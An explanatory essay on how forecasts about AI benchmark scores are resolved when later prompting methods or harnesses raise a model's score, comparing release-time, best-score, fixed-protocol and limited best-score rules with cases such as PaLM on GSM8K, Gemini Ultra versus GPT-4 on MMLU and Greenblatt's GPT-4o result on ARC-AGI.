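# Resolving AI benchmark forecasts when a later prompting method raises an old model's score

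## How a released model's score can rise, and how a forecast is settled

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with an answer key or an automatic check, that researchers use to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves. Forecasters predict, for example, that some model will pass 80% on a given benchmark before the end of next year, and forecasting platforms later grade those predictions against the result.

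Grading the forecast is hard because a model can have more than one score. After a company releases a model, other people may find a better way to prompt it or better software to run it in, and the model then solves more of the same tasks without further training. Whoever settles the forecast has to choose which score counts, and that choice can decide whether the forecaster was right. It could be the score at release, the best score that any later method reaches, the score under a fixed test procedure, or the best score within stated limits on things like cost.

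### What a score depends on

Elicitation is everything people do to bring out a trained model's abilities without retraining it. It covers the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use (such as a calculator or web search) and the surrounding software.

On simple tests, the wording of the instructions now matters fairly little. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, compares four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. All four programs use different instructions and different default settings for randomness in the model's output. When Epoch AI varied both for one model, the average scores only ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could easily be chance on so few questions.

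For longer tasks, such as repairing software, a model has to read files, run commands and react to errors. To do this it needs a harness (many researchers call it a scaffold), the software that feeds it a task, keeps its history and passes on its actions. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, switching the harness alone changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

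*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, the coding harness from the model's developer, Anthropic. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models in the standard harness.

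That doesn't hold everywhere. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a test of three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, where the harness mainly affected how many tokens (word fragments) the models used. Kimi K3, for example, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 1.3 million in another. The similarity between model rankings from different harnesses also varies a great deal by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) puts that agreement at 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the low figure is very uncertain.

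A score can also change by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. Changing the harness reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o solved from 10 to 6. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks in one run and 13 in a repeat with identical settings, so much of any difference on a test this small may be noise.

### A worked example: PaLM on school arithmetic

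The best-known case of elicitation raising a score dates from 2022 and involved PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The benchmark was GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.

In 2022, the standard way to prompt a model was to show it a few solved examples, each with a question and a bare answer, and then the new problem. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) kept this format but included the working in each of eight examples, and the model then wrote out its own working too. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 with the standard prompt. With the new prompt, it first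 writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and then answers 9. This written-out reasoning before an answer is called a chain of thought.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gain almost disappeared when the examples gave the reasoning after the answer or replaced it with a row of dots. The effect also depended on model size, and an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. An elicitation method therefore doesn't add a fixed amount to every model's score.

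In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) then had PaLM solve each problem 40 times, with some randomness so that the attempts differed, and submitted the most common answer. This method, called majority voting, works if correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. PaLM scored 74.4%, compared with 56.5% for a single attempt in the same experiments.

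Majority voting needs no answer key, so anyone could use it on a problem whose answer nobody knows. Pass@k does need a key, because it counts a task as solved if any of k attempts matches the key. If the right answer is 9 and three attempts give 27, 27 and 9, majority voting submits 27 and fails, while pass@3 counts the problem as solved.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added a cheaper trick. They gave the model no examples at all, only the sentence "Let's think step by step". Together with their results, the same PaLM has at least six scores on the same benchmark:

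| How the researchers ran PaLM 540B | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 12.5% |
| Examples with bare answers | 17.9% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% |
| Examples with a chain of thought | 56.9% |
| "Let's think step by step" plus majority voting | 70.1% |
| Examples with a chain of thought plus majority voting | 74.4% |

When Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced PaLM in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* on April 4, 2022, they already reported a score of 58% with a chain of thought, so it is not quite right to say that the model came out at 18% and later climbed to 74%. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, explain that the 58% includes the help of an external calculator. Without one, the score was 56.9%, so the outcome of a forecast that PaLM would reach 57% would have depended on whether a calculator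 was allowed.

Current models reason before answering by default. Anthropic keeps reasoning always on in Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, and a request to disable it returns an error. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that asking such reasoning models for a chain of thought brought a negligible benefit. Gains now come mostly from harnesses and repeated attempts, and the 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, suggest that a released model's score can still rise.

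### Questions, resolvers and the Brier score

A forecasting question usually takes the form "Will X happen by date Y?" or "What will the value of X be on date Y?", where Y is the deadline. The deadline may differ from the closing date, after which forecasters can no longer enter or change a prediction. The resolution criteria, written below the headline, are the conditions that decide how the question is settled. Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, describes them as "akin to a legal contract". The resolver is the person or body that applies them. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, though the platform can appoint a named individual or group for especially important ones.

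Instead of answering Yes or No, the administrators can resolve a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. In both cases, no forecaster receives a score. A benchmark question that doesn't specify the elicitation method could be annulled, because 58% and 74% are both real scores for PaLM and a threshold of 70% falls between them.

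Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* treats a question that names a source as being about the "true answer", unless the question's writer stresses that the source's own statement is the point. This default works well for the hottest year on record, where NASA's figure stands in for a fact about the world. Under the same default, naming a source doesn't settle a question about a benchmark score, because each elicitation method has its own true answer.

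Once the resolver has decided, a scoring rule turns each forecast into a grade. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a scoring rule as a mathematical function that takes a prediction and an outcome and gives a number. A standard one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80% gets

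(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is Yes, and

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the answer is No.

For scale, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community's combined forecast on questions that resolved in 2021.

Because the error is squared, forecasters can do no better on average than to report what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Someone who believes there is an 80% chance can expect a penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by reporting 80%, and a worse one of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 by claiming certainty. But if the criteria don't specify the elicitation method, forecasters also have to guess which benchmark score the resolver will pick. Depending on that choice, the forecaster in the example gets 0.04 or 0.64 for the same forecast about the same model.

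### The four rules

Let S(m, e) be the score of model m on a given benchmark under elicitation e, which includes the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. This is the same idea as Zhang and colleagues' B(M, H), the score of a model in a harness. Retraining changes m, so a version of GPT-3 trained further on thousands of maths problems counts as a new model with its own scores.

Let E be the set of all elicitations for which someone has published a result for m by the deadline. The four rules are then:

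- The release-time rule settles the forecast by S(m, e₀), where e₀ is the elicitation behind the score reported when the model comes out, or within a short stated window.
- The best-score rule settles it by the highest value of S(m, e) for any e in E.
- The fixed-protocol rule settles it by S(m, e*), where e* is one prompt, harness and set of settings that the resolution criteria specify in advance.
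- The limited best-score rule settles it by the highest value of S(m, e) for those e in E that respect stated limits on cost, tools or number of attempts.

If a question is about AI in general and not one named model, the resolver applies the rule to every eligible model and takes the highest result.

The limited best-score rule can never give a higher score than the best-score rule, because it picks from a smaller set. The release-time rule can't either, as long as the release score is public by the deadline, because e₀ is then also in E. The fixed-protocol score may be higher or lower than the release score, depending on how generous the protocol is.

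PaLM's figures from 2022 show how much the score can depend on the rule. The release-time rule gives 58% and the best-score rule gives 74.4%. A fixed protocol of eight examples with only final answers, an ordinary choice at the time, gives 17.9%. A limited rule that allows any prompt but only one attempt and no calculator gives 56.9%.

### Four dates

The definition of E depends on a deadline and on the word "published". People easily confuse four dates: the model's release, the day someone discovers the method, the day someone publishes the result of applying it to this model, and the question's deadline.

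A prompting method can be older than the model whose score it raises. The chain-of-thought paper first appeared in January 2022 and the majority-voting paper in March, both before Google announced PaLM in April. Google's research blog reported PaLM's highest score, 74%, on May 11. A rule that excludes "methods discovered after release" would therefore have allowed majority voting, but a rule that excludes "results published after release" would have ruled out the 74% result.

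### An invented case

Suppose a company announces that its next model, Heron, will come out in the spring of 2027. In January, forecasters begin predicting whether Heron will score at least 70% on a benchmark of 500 engineering problems by December 31, 2027.

The company releases Heron on March 1 and reports a score of 62%, from one attempt per problem in its own harness. An independent tester runs it in a plain harness, with one attempt per problem and no web access, and gets 57%. In September a graduate student finds that Heron does better if it drafts five solutions and then compares them. On November 10 she publishes a score of 71%, at a cost of $3 per problem. Meanwhile, a start-up has built a harness that makes 200 attempts at each problem and picks among them without seeing the answer key. On December 12 the start-up publishes a score of 83%, at a cost of $90 per problem.

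The fixed protocol in this example is the independent tester's, and the limited rule allows up to $5 per problem.

| Rule | Score that counts | At least 70%? | Brier score of an 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release-time | 62% | No | 0.64 |
| Best-score | 83% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Fixed-protocol | 57% | No | 0.64 |
| Limited best-score | 71% | Yes | 0.04 |

Nobody disputes the measurements, but the four rules give four different scores, and two give a Yes and two give a No. With a threshold of 75%, only the best-score rule would give a Yes. If the start-up had not published until January 8, that Yes would hold only if the criteria counted methods discovered by the deadline, rather than only results published by then.

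## The case for the score reported at release

Under the release-time rule, the forecasts in the Heron example would have resolved on March 1, when the company reported 62%. Nothing the student or the start-up did later would have changed the outcome. The argument for this rule has four premises.

One argument for using the score reported at release is that people who ask how well AI will do on a benchmark by the end of next year usually want to know how fast AI companies are improving their models. The score a company publishes with a new model measures this fairly directly. A score that an outsider gets from the same model eight months later also depends on how many people kept working on ways to prompt it.

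The score reported at release is also available early, so forecasters find out how they did while they still remember their reasons. Metaculus' *What MMLU benchmark score will Google DeepMind's Gemini model have on release?* (2023) concerned MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The question opened on October 27, 2023, and could have stayed open until the end of 2024, but Metaculus resolved it on December 6, 2023, the day Google announced Gemini.

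Resolving by the score reported at release also means that only an error in the original report would be a reason to reopen the question. A model's best score can rise for as long as people experiment with it, but the score a company published on a given day doesn't change.

The last premise is that a claim about a model should not depend on prompting methods people invent later. If someone finds a better prompt in September for a model released in March, only the prompt has changed. A forecaster who is good at predicting what models can do may have no idea how many people will keep looking for better prompts for an old one.

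### How people write such questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI present in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Traders on the betting site Polymarket can bet on whether the next Claude Opus model will "debut" on it with at least 50%. Orrery's page tracking the market, *Will the next Claude Opus model debut with a Humanity's Last Exam ...*, reproduces the rules. The resolver reads the score on the Center's results site at noon Eastern time on the day after the model first appears there. If several Opus versions appear on the same day, the highest score counts, but a version that appears a day later does not. If no new Opus appears by December 31, 2026, the answer is No. On July 28, 2026, a share that pays $1 for a Yes cost 47 cents, so traders thought the chance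 was about even.

This rule uses the first posted score, which may not be the score at release. Under the rules, whether the model was available before the listing "is irrelevant for this market." If Anthropic released an Opus model in March and the Center first listed it in October, the October score would count, with whatever settings the Center was using by then. In a similar market, Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini model debut at a score ...*, the resolver instead checks the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers, at noon on the day after Google releases the model.

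Manifold is a play-money prediction market where the person who writes a question usually also resolves it. Its question *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy ...* is about the science benchmark GPQA. OpenAI could reach the score "using any method", but only the first credible publication of the model's results counted. The question resolved Yes after OpenAI released GPT-5.

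Another Manifold market allows more time. It resolves on whether any model scores at least 70% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, "within 3 months of its release". In 2025 traders put the chance at 5%, according to the list of related markets on Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*. Google has since passed 70% with a release score alone. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reported a score of 84.6%, which the benchmark's organisers had verified.

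### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

The premise about later ideas is the weakest of the four, because a release score already depends on elicitation methods that the developer chose and sometimes invented for the release. Google's launch of Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, is a good test of this premise.

In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced on December 6 that Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts, whose level the benchmark's creators put at 89.8%. They credited part of the result to "our new benchmark approach." Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), compares Ultra's score with a previous record of 86.4%, set by OpenAI's GPT-4 with five solved examples in the prompt. Ultra scored 83.7% when it was also given five examples.

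Google used a variant of majority voting in which the model writes 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agree, the system submits their answer. Otherwise, it submits the model's most likely answer without any written reasoning. Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of the 32 chains end in answer B, the system submits B, but if the most popular answer has only 12 votes, it submits the answer produced without reasoning. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using questions outside the test.

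The fallback to the model's immediate answer raised Ultra's score but not GPT-4's. According to the appendix of the Gemini report, Ultra scored 84.0% with immediate answers alone, 85.0% with the 32 chains of thought alone and 90.0% with the two combined. GPT-4 rose from 84.2% to 87.3% with the chains alone and stayed there with the combination. GPT-4 led Ultra by 2.7 points when both were given five examples, but trailed by 2.7 points with Google's method.

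Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and a major investor, replied within a week. Its researchers had recently developed Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4 for medical exams. For each new question, Medprompt finds similar questions with known answers and shows them to the model, along with chains of thought the model wrote for them. It then asks the new question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes a majority vote.

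On December 12, 2023, Eric Horvitz, Harsha Nori and Yin Tat Lee published GPT-4's MMLU results in Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*. GPT-4 scored 89.1% using Medprompt with five calls per question, and 89.56% with 20. Adding simpler prompts and having GPT-4 help decide between the answers raised the score to 90.10%, against Gemini Ultra's 90.04%. The exam has roughly 14,000 test questions, so the lead is about eight questions and could easily be chance. The whole effort took "just a couple of days".

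These are the scores that count under each rule, using what the two companies had published by the end of 2023:

| Rule | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra | First to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release-time | 86.4% | 90.0% | Gemini Ultra, December 6 |
| Best-score | 90.1% | 90.0% | Gemini Ultra, December 6 |
| Best-score, only for models open to the public | 90.1% | None yet | GPT-4, December 12 |
| Fixed-protocol (five examples) | 86.4% | 83.7% | Neither |
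| Fixed-protocol (Google's 32-sample method) | 87.3% | 90.0% | Gemini Ultra, December 6 |
| Limited best-score (one answer per question) | 86.4% | 84.0% | Neither |

Medprompt changed which model was ahead at the end of the year and whether GPT-4 ever reached 90%, but under the plain best-score rule it did not change which model reached 90% first.

The third row is there because Google announced Ultra before anyone could use it. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that developers would get it early the next year and that Google was still refining it with further training. In the notation of the four rules, further training changes m, so the Ultra that customers eventually received may have differed from the model that scored 90.0%. A Metaculus question by the user Haiku (2023) still gave December 6 as Gemini's release date. By then Google had made the smaller Gemini Pro available to the public, but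 not Ultra.

GPT-4's figures have a similar problem. OpenAI reported the 86.4% for the original model in March 2023, but Microsoft's chart lists GPT-4-1106, a version from that November. Some of the 3.7-point rise may therefore come from retraining. Microsoft's method also relied on confidence scores that OpenAI did not yet offer to the public.

Only a fairly modest part of the premise about later ideas remains. Google's fallback rule and Microsoft's mixture of prompts are much the same kind of technique (Microsoft itself called them related), yet the release-time rule counts Google's and ignores Microsoft's. The rule therefore suits a question about what Google will report much better than a question about which model knows more about law and physics.

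A release-time rule does not always produce a quick answer. A Manifold market on whether Gemini would perform better than GPT-4 was supposed to resolve as soon as accurate evaluations were available after the release. Its creator resolved it Yes around February 1, 2025, more than a year after the launch, by comparing two later models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. One commenter, who had no stake in the market, thought the launch results were closer to what the criteria described, but then remembered the arguments about comparing 32 samples with five examples and called the resolution debatable.

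### When the first score misleads

A first score can be too low because the tester used the wrong settings. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an outside evaluation of Gemini Pro, found that the model's safety filters blocked some exam questions. With the filters on, Gemini Pro responded to 85% of the MMLU questions on moral scenarios but only 28% of those on human sexuality. The researchers turned the filters off for the scores they reported. Another tester might have counted the blocked questions as wrong, although the overall score would not have dropped far, because only two of the 57 subjects were badly affected. Agentic benchmarks leave more room for a bad match between model and harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had a low first score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

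Published scores for the same model can differ widely. The evaluation company LayerLens reports 30.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 in *Claude Opus 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam*, while the directory There's An AI For That lists a self-reported 46.9% in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Neither source is strong, and the gap may come from different settings. But a market that accepts the first figure from any tester could resolve on scores about 16 points apart, depending on who published first.

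Even the developer's announcement may contain two scores. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 56.8% without them, according to the summary *Humanity's Last Exam*. As with PaLM and its calculator, how a forecast with a 60% threshold resolves would depend on whether tools were allowed.

Companies also decide when to release a model and whether to submit it for testing. A Polymarket question from 2026 asked whether the official leaderboard would list any Claude model at 55% or more by June 30. Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55% ...* shows a Yes at 4 cents, although both of Anthropic's own figures for Mythos Preview were above 55%. Traders were mostly betting on whether a strong enough Claude model would appear on the list in time. CryptoSlate's *Claude score on Humanity's Last Exam by June 30?* argued that the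 timing of products and tests mattered as much as the model's ability in the same set of markets. A No in such a market can mean that the models were weak or nobody posted a score. The Manifold market on Gemini and GPT-4 allowed for this and would have resolved N/A if Google had released only a chat product and internal benchmark results.

### How long the window should be

Supporters of the release-time rule can reply that the resolver should wait a short time after release. During that time, a tester can notice that a filter blocked a fifth of the answers and rerun the test, and other people with access to the model can check the developer's figure. Waiting doesn't help if a company never submits its model, and it doesn't remove the effect of elicitation on the developer's own score.

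New methods can arrive almost as quickly as corrections. By December 25, 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the start-up Poetiq had raised the model's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks to 75% by changing the prompt and the surrounding code, about 15 points above the previous best (The Decoder, 2025). Google published PaLM's 74% on school arithmetic 37 days after announcing the model. Microsoft's 90.10% with GPT-4 came nine months after the model's first version but only five weeks after the November version.

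A one-week window would have excluded all three results. A one-month window would have admitted only Poetiq's, and a three-month window would have admitted all three if the November GPT-4 counts as a new release. These cases may exaggerate how fast such gains usually arrive, because quick successes are probably more likely to become well known. Still, a three-month window seems to work much like the best-score rule with an early deadline, so it needs the same detailed rules about who may submit a result and which software is allowed. For example, in February 2026, less than two months before the deadline, the creator of Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark ...* added that general-purpose harnesses counted but harnesses built for that benchmark did not.

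A longer window also delays the answer. With a three-month window, a model released on December 20 has no final score until March 20. If the window instead closes at the question's December 31 deadline, other people have only 11 days to raise that model's score, compared with three months for a model released in January. A longer window would also favor famous models, since more people try to improve their scores.

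A short window leaves some real abilities uncounted, but for questions about AI in general the omission may be temporary, because developers often build a successful method into their next model. *From Medprompt to o1*, a later Microsoft study, found that even without special prompting, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt. Under the release-time rule, a forecast that AI would reach that level would have come true a little later, but the same forecast about GPT-4 itself would have been wrong.

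For a question about what companies will release, a week or two is probably enough time to correct a score. The criteria could let the original tester repeat the test in that time to fix a fault, such as a blocked answer or a broken tool, but exclude new prompting methods. The resolver would then need to decide whether a change repaired a fault or improved the method, which is easy when a safety filter blocked an answer and harder when the harness merely suits one model better than another.

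## The case for the best score any later method reaches

Under the best-score rule, the resolver in the Heron example would use the start-up's 83% instead of the company's 62%. People who prefer this rule usually want to know what a model can do and see a low early score as weak evidence about that.

### What one success proves

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI let some outsiders try GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen reminded other users, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means collecting answers from the model. Gwern (2020) added that GPT-3 had seemed to fail at many things, but that "the failure was mine" because a different prompt or settings nearly always worked in the end.

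*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a typical case. GPT-3 answered "two" when asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Users found that it could turn down such questions if the prompt told it not to answer nonsense, so a tester who concluded from the first answer that it couldn't tell sense from nonsense would have been wrong. A wrong answer can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it interpreted the request as a different task. A long run of right answers to new questions is much harder to explain if the model lacks the ability.

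In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin claimed that GPTs would "NEVER" solve a puzzle he called simple, and then paid for a test of that claim. The puzzle has four symbols: A#, #A, B# and #B. When the # signs of two neighbors face each other, the solver deletes both symbols if their letters match and swaps them if the letters differ. For example, B# A# #B becomes B# #B A#, which becomes A#. Taelin made the claim in a post quoted in Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, and wrote that all existing AIs failed at the puzzle.

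Taelin then offered $10,000, in *A::B Prompting Challenge*, for a prompt that solved at least 90% of random 12-symbol puzzles. According to XAGI Labs' *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, the success rate rose from about 10% to over 90% within 48 hours. One entry, cschubiner's *VictorTaelin prompt challenge*, replaced #A and #B with %A and %B, presumably so that the model would confuse the symbols less often. Entrants could choose any public model, so the result refutes the claim about all existing AIs but is weaker evidence about any particular one. Without the $10,000 prize, fewer people would have looked for a better prompt, and 10% might have remained the best known score for a long time.

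### When a model has an ability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, work out what such a success has to look like. They think most researchers already hold the simple view that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt, the randomness settings and the surrounding software. This view is close to the best-score rule, since one good set of conditions is enough, however many bad ones there are.

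Reliability matters because even a useless model succeeds occasionally. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every word fragment at random. It has a tiny chance of answering any question correctly, but nobody would say that it knows the subject.

A model can also give right answers by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without adding the numbers. A model that memorized the test also answers correctly without doing the task. Harding and Sharadin therefore count only cases in which the model is "trying" to do the task, meaning that the task is the best explanation of its output. If a model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the + sign.

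On their final definition, a model has an ability if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. To compare two models fairly, they would look for the best conditions for each, even if that means using different prompts.

### Why a No is provisional

Let Bₜ be the best score anyone has published for a model by day t. New results can raise Bₜ, but only withdrawing a result can lower it. Let C be the model's ceiling, the highest score that any possible elicitation would reach. Nobody knows C, but it is at least Bₜ.

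If Heron's best known score is 71% and the threshold is 70%, the answer is Yes and will remain Yes. If its best known score is 62%, that might be the most it can reach, or a later method might raise it past 70%. A resolver can therefore settle on Yes the day someone publishes a high enough score, but has to wait for the deadline to settle on No.

The deadline also changes what people are forecasting. "Can Heron score 70%?" becomes "Will anyone have shown by December 31 that Heron can score 70%?" The probability of a Yes is then

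P(C ≥ 70%) × P(someone shows it in time, given that C ≥ 70%).

A forecaster who is 90% sure that the ability is there, but sees only a 60% chance that someone will demonstrate it in time, should forecast 54%. The second factor depends on how many people search, how much money they have and whether they publish. That's a real cost of the rule for anyone who only wanted to forecast the model. (Some of the people searching may also be traders with money on the answer.)

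Taking the highest of many scores also rewards luck. Suppose Heron has a 68% chance of solving each of the 500 problems. A single run then reaches 70% about 18% of the time, but the best of 20 runs reaches it about 98% of the time. Real models solve some problems almost always and others almost never, so their scores vary less between runs than in this example. Still, a threshold just above a model's usual score is easy to pass by repeating the run. The resolver can remove most of this luck by requiring the average of several runs under the winning method, which is also closer to Harding and Sharadin's idea of reliability.

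### Estimating the ceiling

Forecasters can get some idea of how far a score might still rise by counting the problems that any model has solved. Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath, its benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once as of October 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70%.

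Counting every problem solved in at least one attempt captures abilities that a single run would usually miss. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. With a 1% chance per attempt, it is about 28%. If many more attempts add hardly any new problems, the count is probably close to the ceiling for those models and methods.

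An ever-solved count is a form of pass@k, so it too depends on the answer key. For the 57% to settle a forecast, a single system would have to solve all of those problems and also pick out its own correct answers. The count is also useless for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses at random among four options would get about 99% of the questions right at least once in 16 attempts.

The October 2025 estimate covers models that are now more than a year old. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics benchmarks. That month, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved as of August. The estimated ceiling could still guide a forecast about one of the 2025 models, but not one about AI in general, because each new model has its own ceiling.

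### GPT-4o and 8,000 programs per puzzle

The argument so far depends on a high score being evidence about the model, but if people build elaborate software around the model, the score might be mostly their achievement. In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a result that made this problem hard to avoid.

The benchmark was the original version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

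In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) explains that he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a Python program that carries out each puzzle's rule, rather than to produce the finished grid. He gave it each puzzle as both an image and text, along with handwritten examples of careful reasoning, and collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle. His script ran these programs on the example pairs and chose the 12 that came closest. He then showed GPT-4o the outputs of those 12, and it wrote about 3,000 corrected versions. The script took the programs that got every example right, ran them on the new grid and submitted the three most common results.

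The script never saw the answer key. It could check the programs because every puzzle comes with solved examples. Greenblatt's figures make it possible to see what each addition contributed:

| What Greenblatt used | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, with a simple text version of the grids | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt, with more detailed text versions | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt, more programs | 2,048 | 34% |
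| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus corrections | About 8,160 | 50% |

The corrections helped most. Greenblatt estimated that without them, his best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%. The project took him about six days and $40,000 in GPT-4o fees.

Greenblatt first presented the 50% as a record, since the previous best was 34%. But the 34% came from a private set of puzzles, and commenters pointed out that the earlier method had scored about 52% on the public set that he used. He agreed that this mattered and corrected the post. Others worried that GPT-4o had seen the public puzzles in training. ARC Prize, which organizes the contest, then ran his method on puzzles it had not published, and the method went to the top of its leaderboard for systems that use commercial models. ARC Prize gives his score as 43%, with 2,048 programs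 per puzzle.

### The Manifold market on GPT-4 and Claude Opus

The Manifold market *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?* was to resolve Yes if there were "public demonstrations of GPT4 or Claude Opus solving at least 50%" of the questions that year. Greenblatt's score of exactly 50% met that threshold but not the one in the title, which required more than 50%.

Greenblatt's score could easily have been slightly different. He had tested 100 randomly chosen puzzles, which gave a standard error of 5 points. If he had made two submissions per puzzle, as the leaderboard allowed, he would have scored 48%. An earlier version of the method had scored 51% before he fixed a bug.

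The traders mostly argued about whether GPT-4o had solved the puzzles at all. One trader on the No side was willing to accept text versions of the grids, detailed instructions, different prompts for different types of puzzle and several tries with feedback. He rejected a script that collected thousands of programs, ranked them and sent the best ones back for correction. He thought the script had solved ARC with GPT-4o's help, and that the intelligence came from Greenblatt. He argued that if the puzzles had used grids with seven sides, only Greenblatt could have adapted.

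A trader on the other side replied that the script and the model had achieved something together that neither could have done alone. A fixed script could never have solved half the puzzles without GPT-4o. He did not think this earned a full Yes, however. He first suggested something between 50% and a Yes, then wished for 75%, and later leaned towards 85%. (Manifold allows a market to resolve to a percentage, which pays both sides in part.)

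Others wanted the creator to cancel the market. One trader objected that the creator had already said a result like Greenblatt's would count, and that people had traded on that statement. The creator appeared to endorse cancellation by liking a comment, but then said the like was an accident. The creator held that the market relied on the public evaluation set, whose rules allowed hybrid systems.

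That answered the traders' main question but raised another about which score should count. The creator also said the market was following the public leaderboard, which showed Greenblatt's approach at 42%, 8 points below the threshold. The approach had reached the threshold on the public puzzles. The market's description mentioned neither the leaderboard nor the public puzzles. While the dispute was still open, traders put the chance of a Yes at 28%, probably because of both the leaderboard score and doubts about hybrid systems.

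Two other results are related but do not settle the question. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score on the private puzzles rose to 55.5% that year, but the prize contest excluded closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude Opus. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a method inspired by Greenblatt's that took first place on the public leaderboard, but it used Claude Sonnet, and the market had named only Opus.

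Greenblatt later created his own Manifold market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, in which he set a cost limit and excluded methods that seemed to work only on the public puzzles.

### Does the score belong to the model?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post made much the same objection as the No side, writing that a human had studied the benchmark, devised a strategy and then handed part of the work to GPT-4o. Greenblatt replied that nobody judges people this way. Engineers rely on schooling and design software, and we still say they do engineering. Similarly, a person who gives a model structure, examples and many tries hasn't necessarily done the thinking.

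Greenblatt has the better of this argument, I would say, if the claim is only that GPT-4o did substantial work.

Choosing among thousands of random Python programs would fail, so GPT-4o's programs must already have been close to the right ones. But the script was also necessary, since GPT-4o on its own scored 9% on the leaderboard, according to one of the Manifold traders. There is no correct way to divide the points above 9% between the model and the script, because the contribution of each depends on the other.

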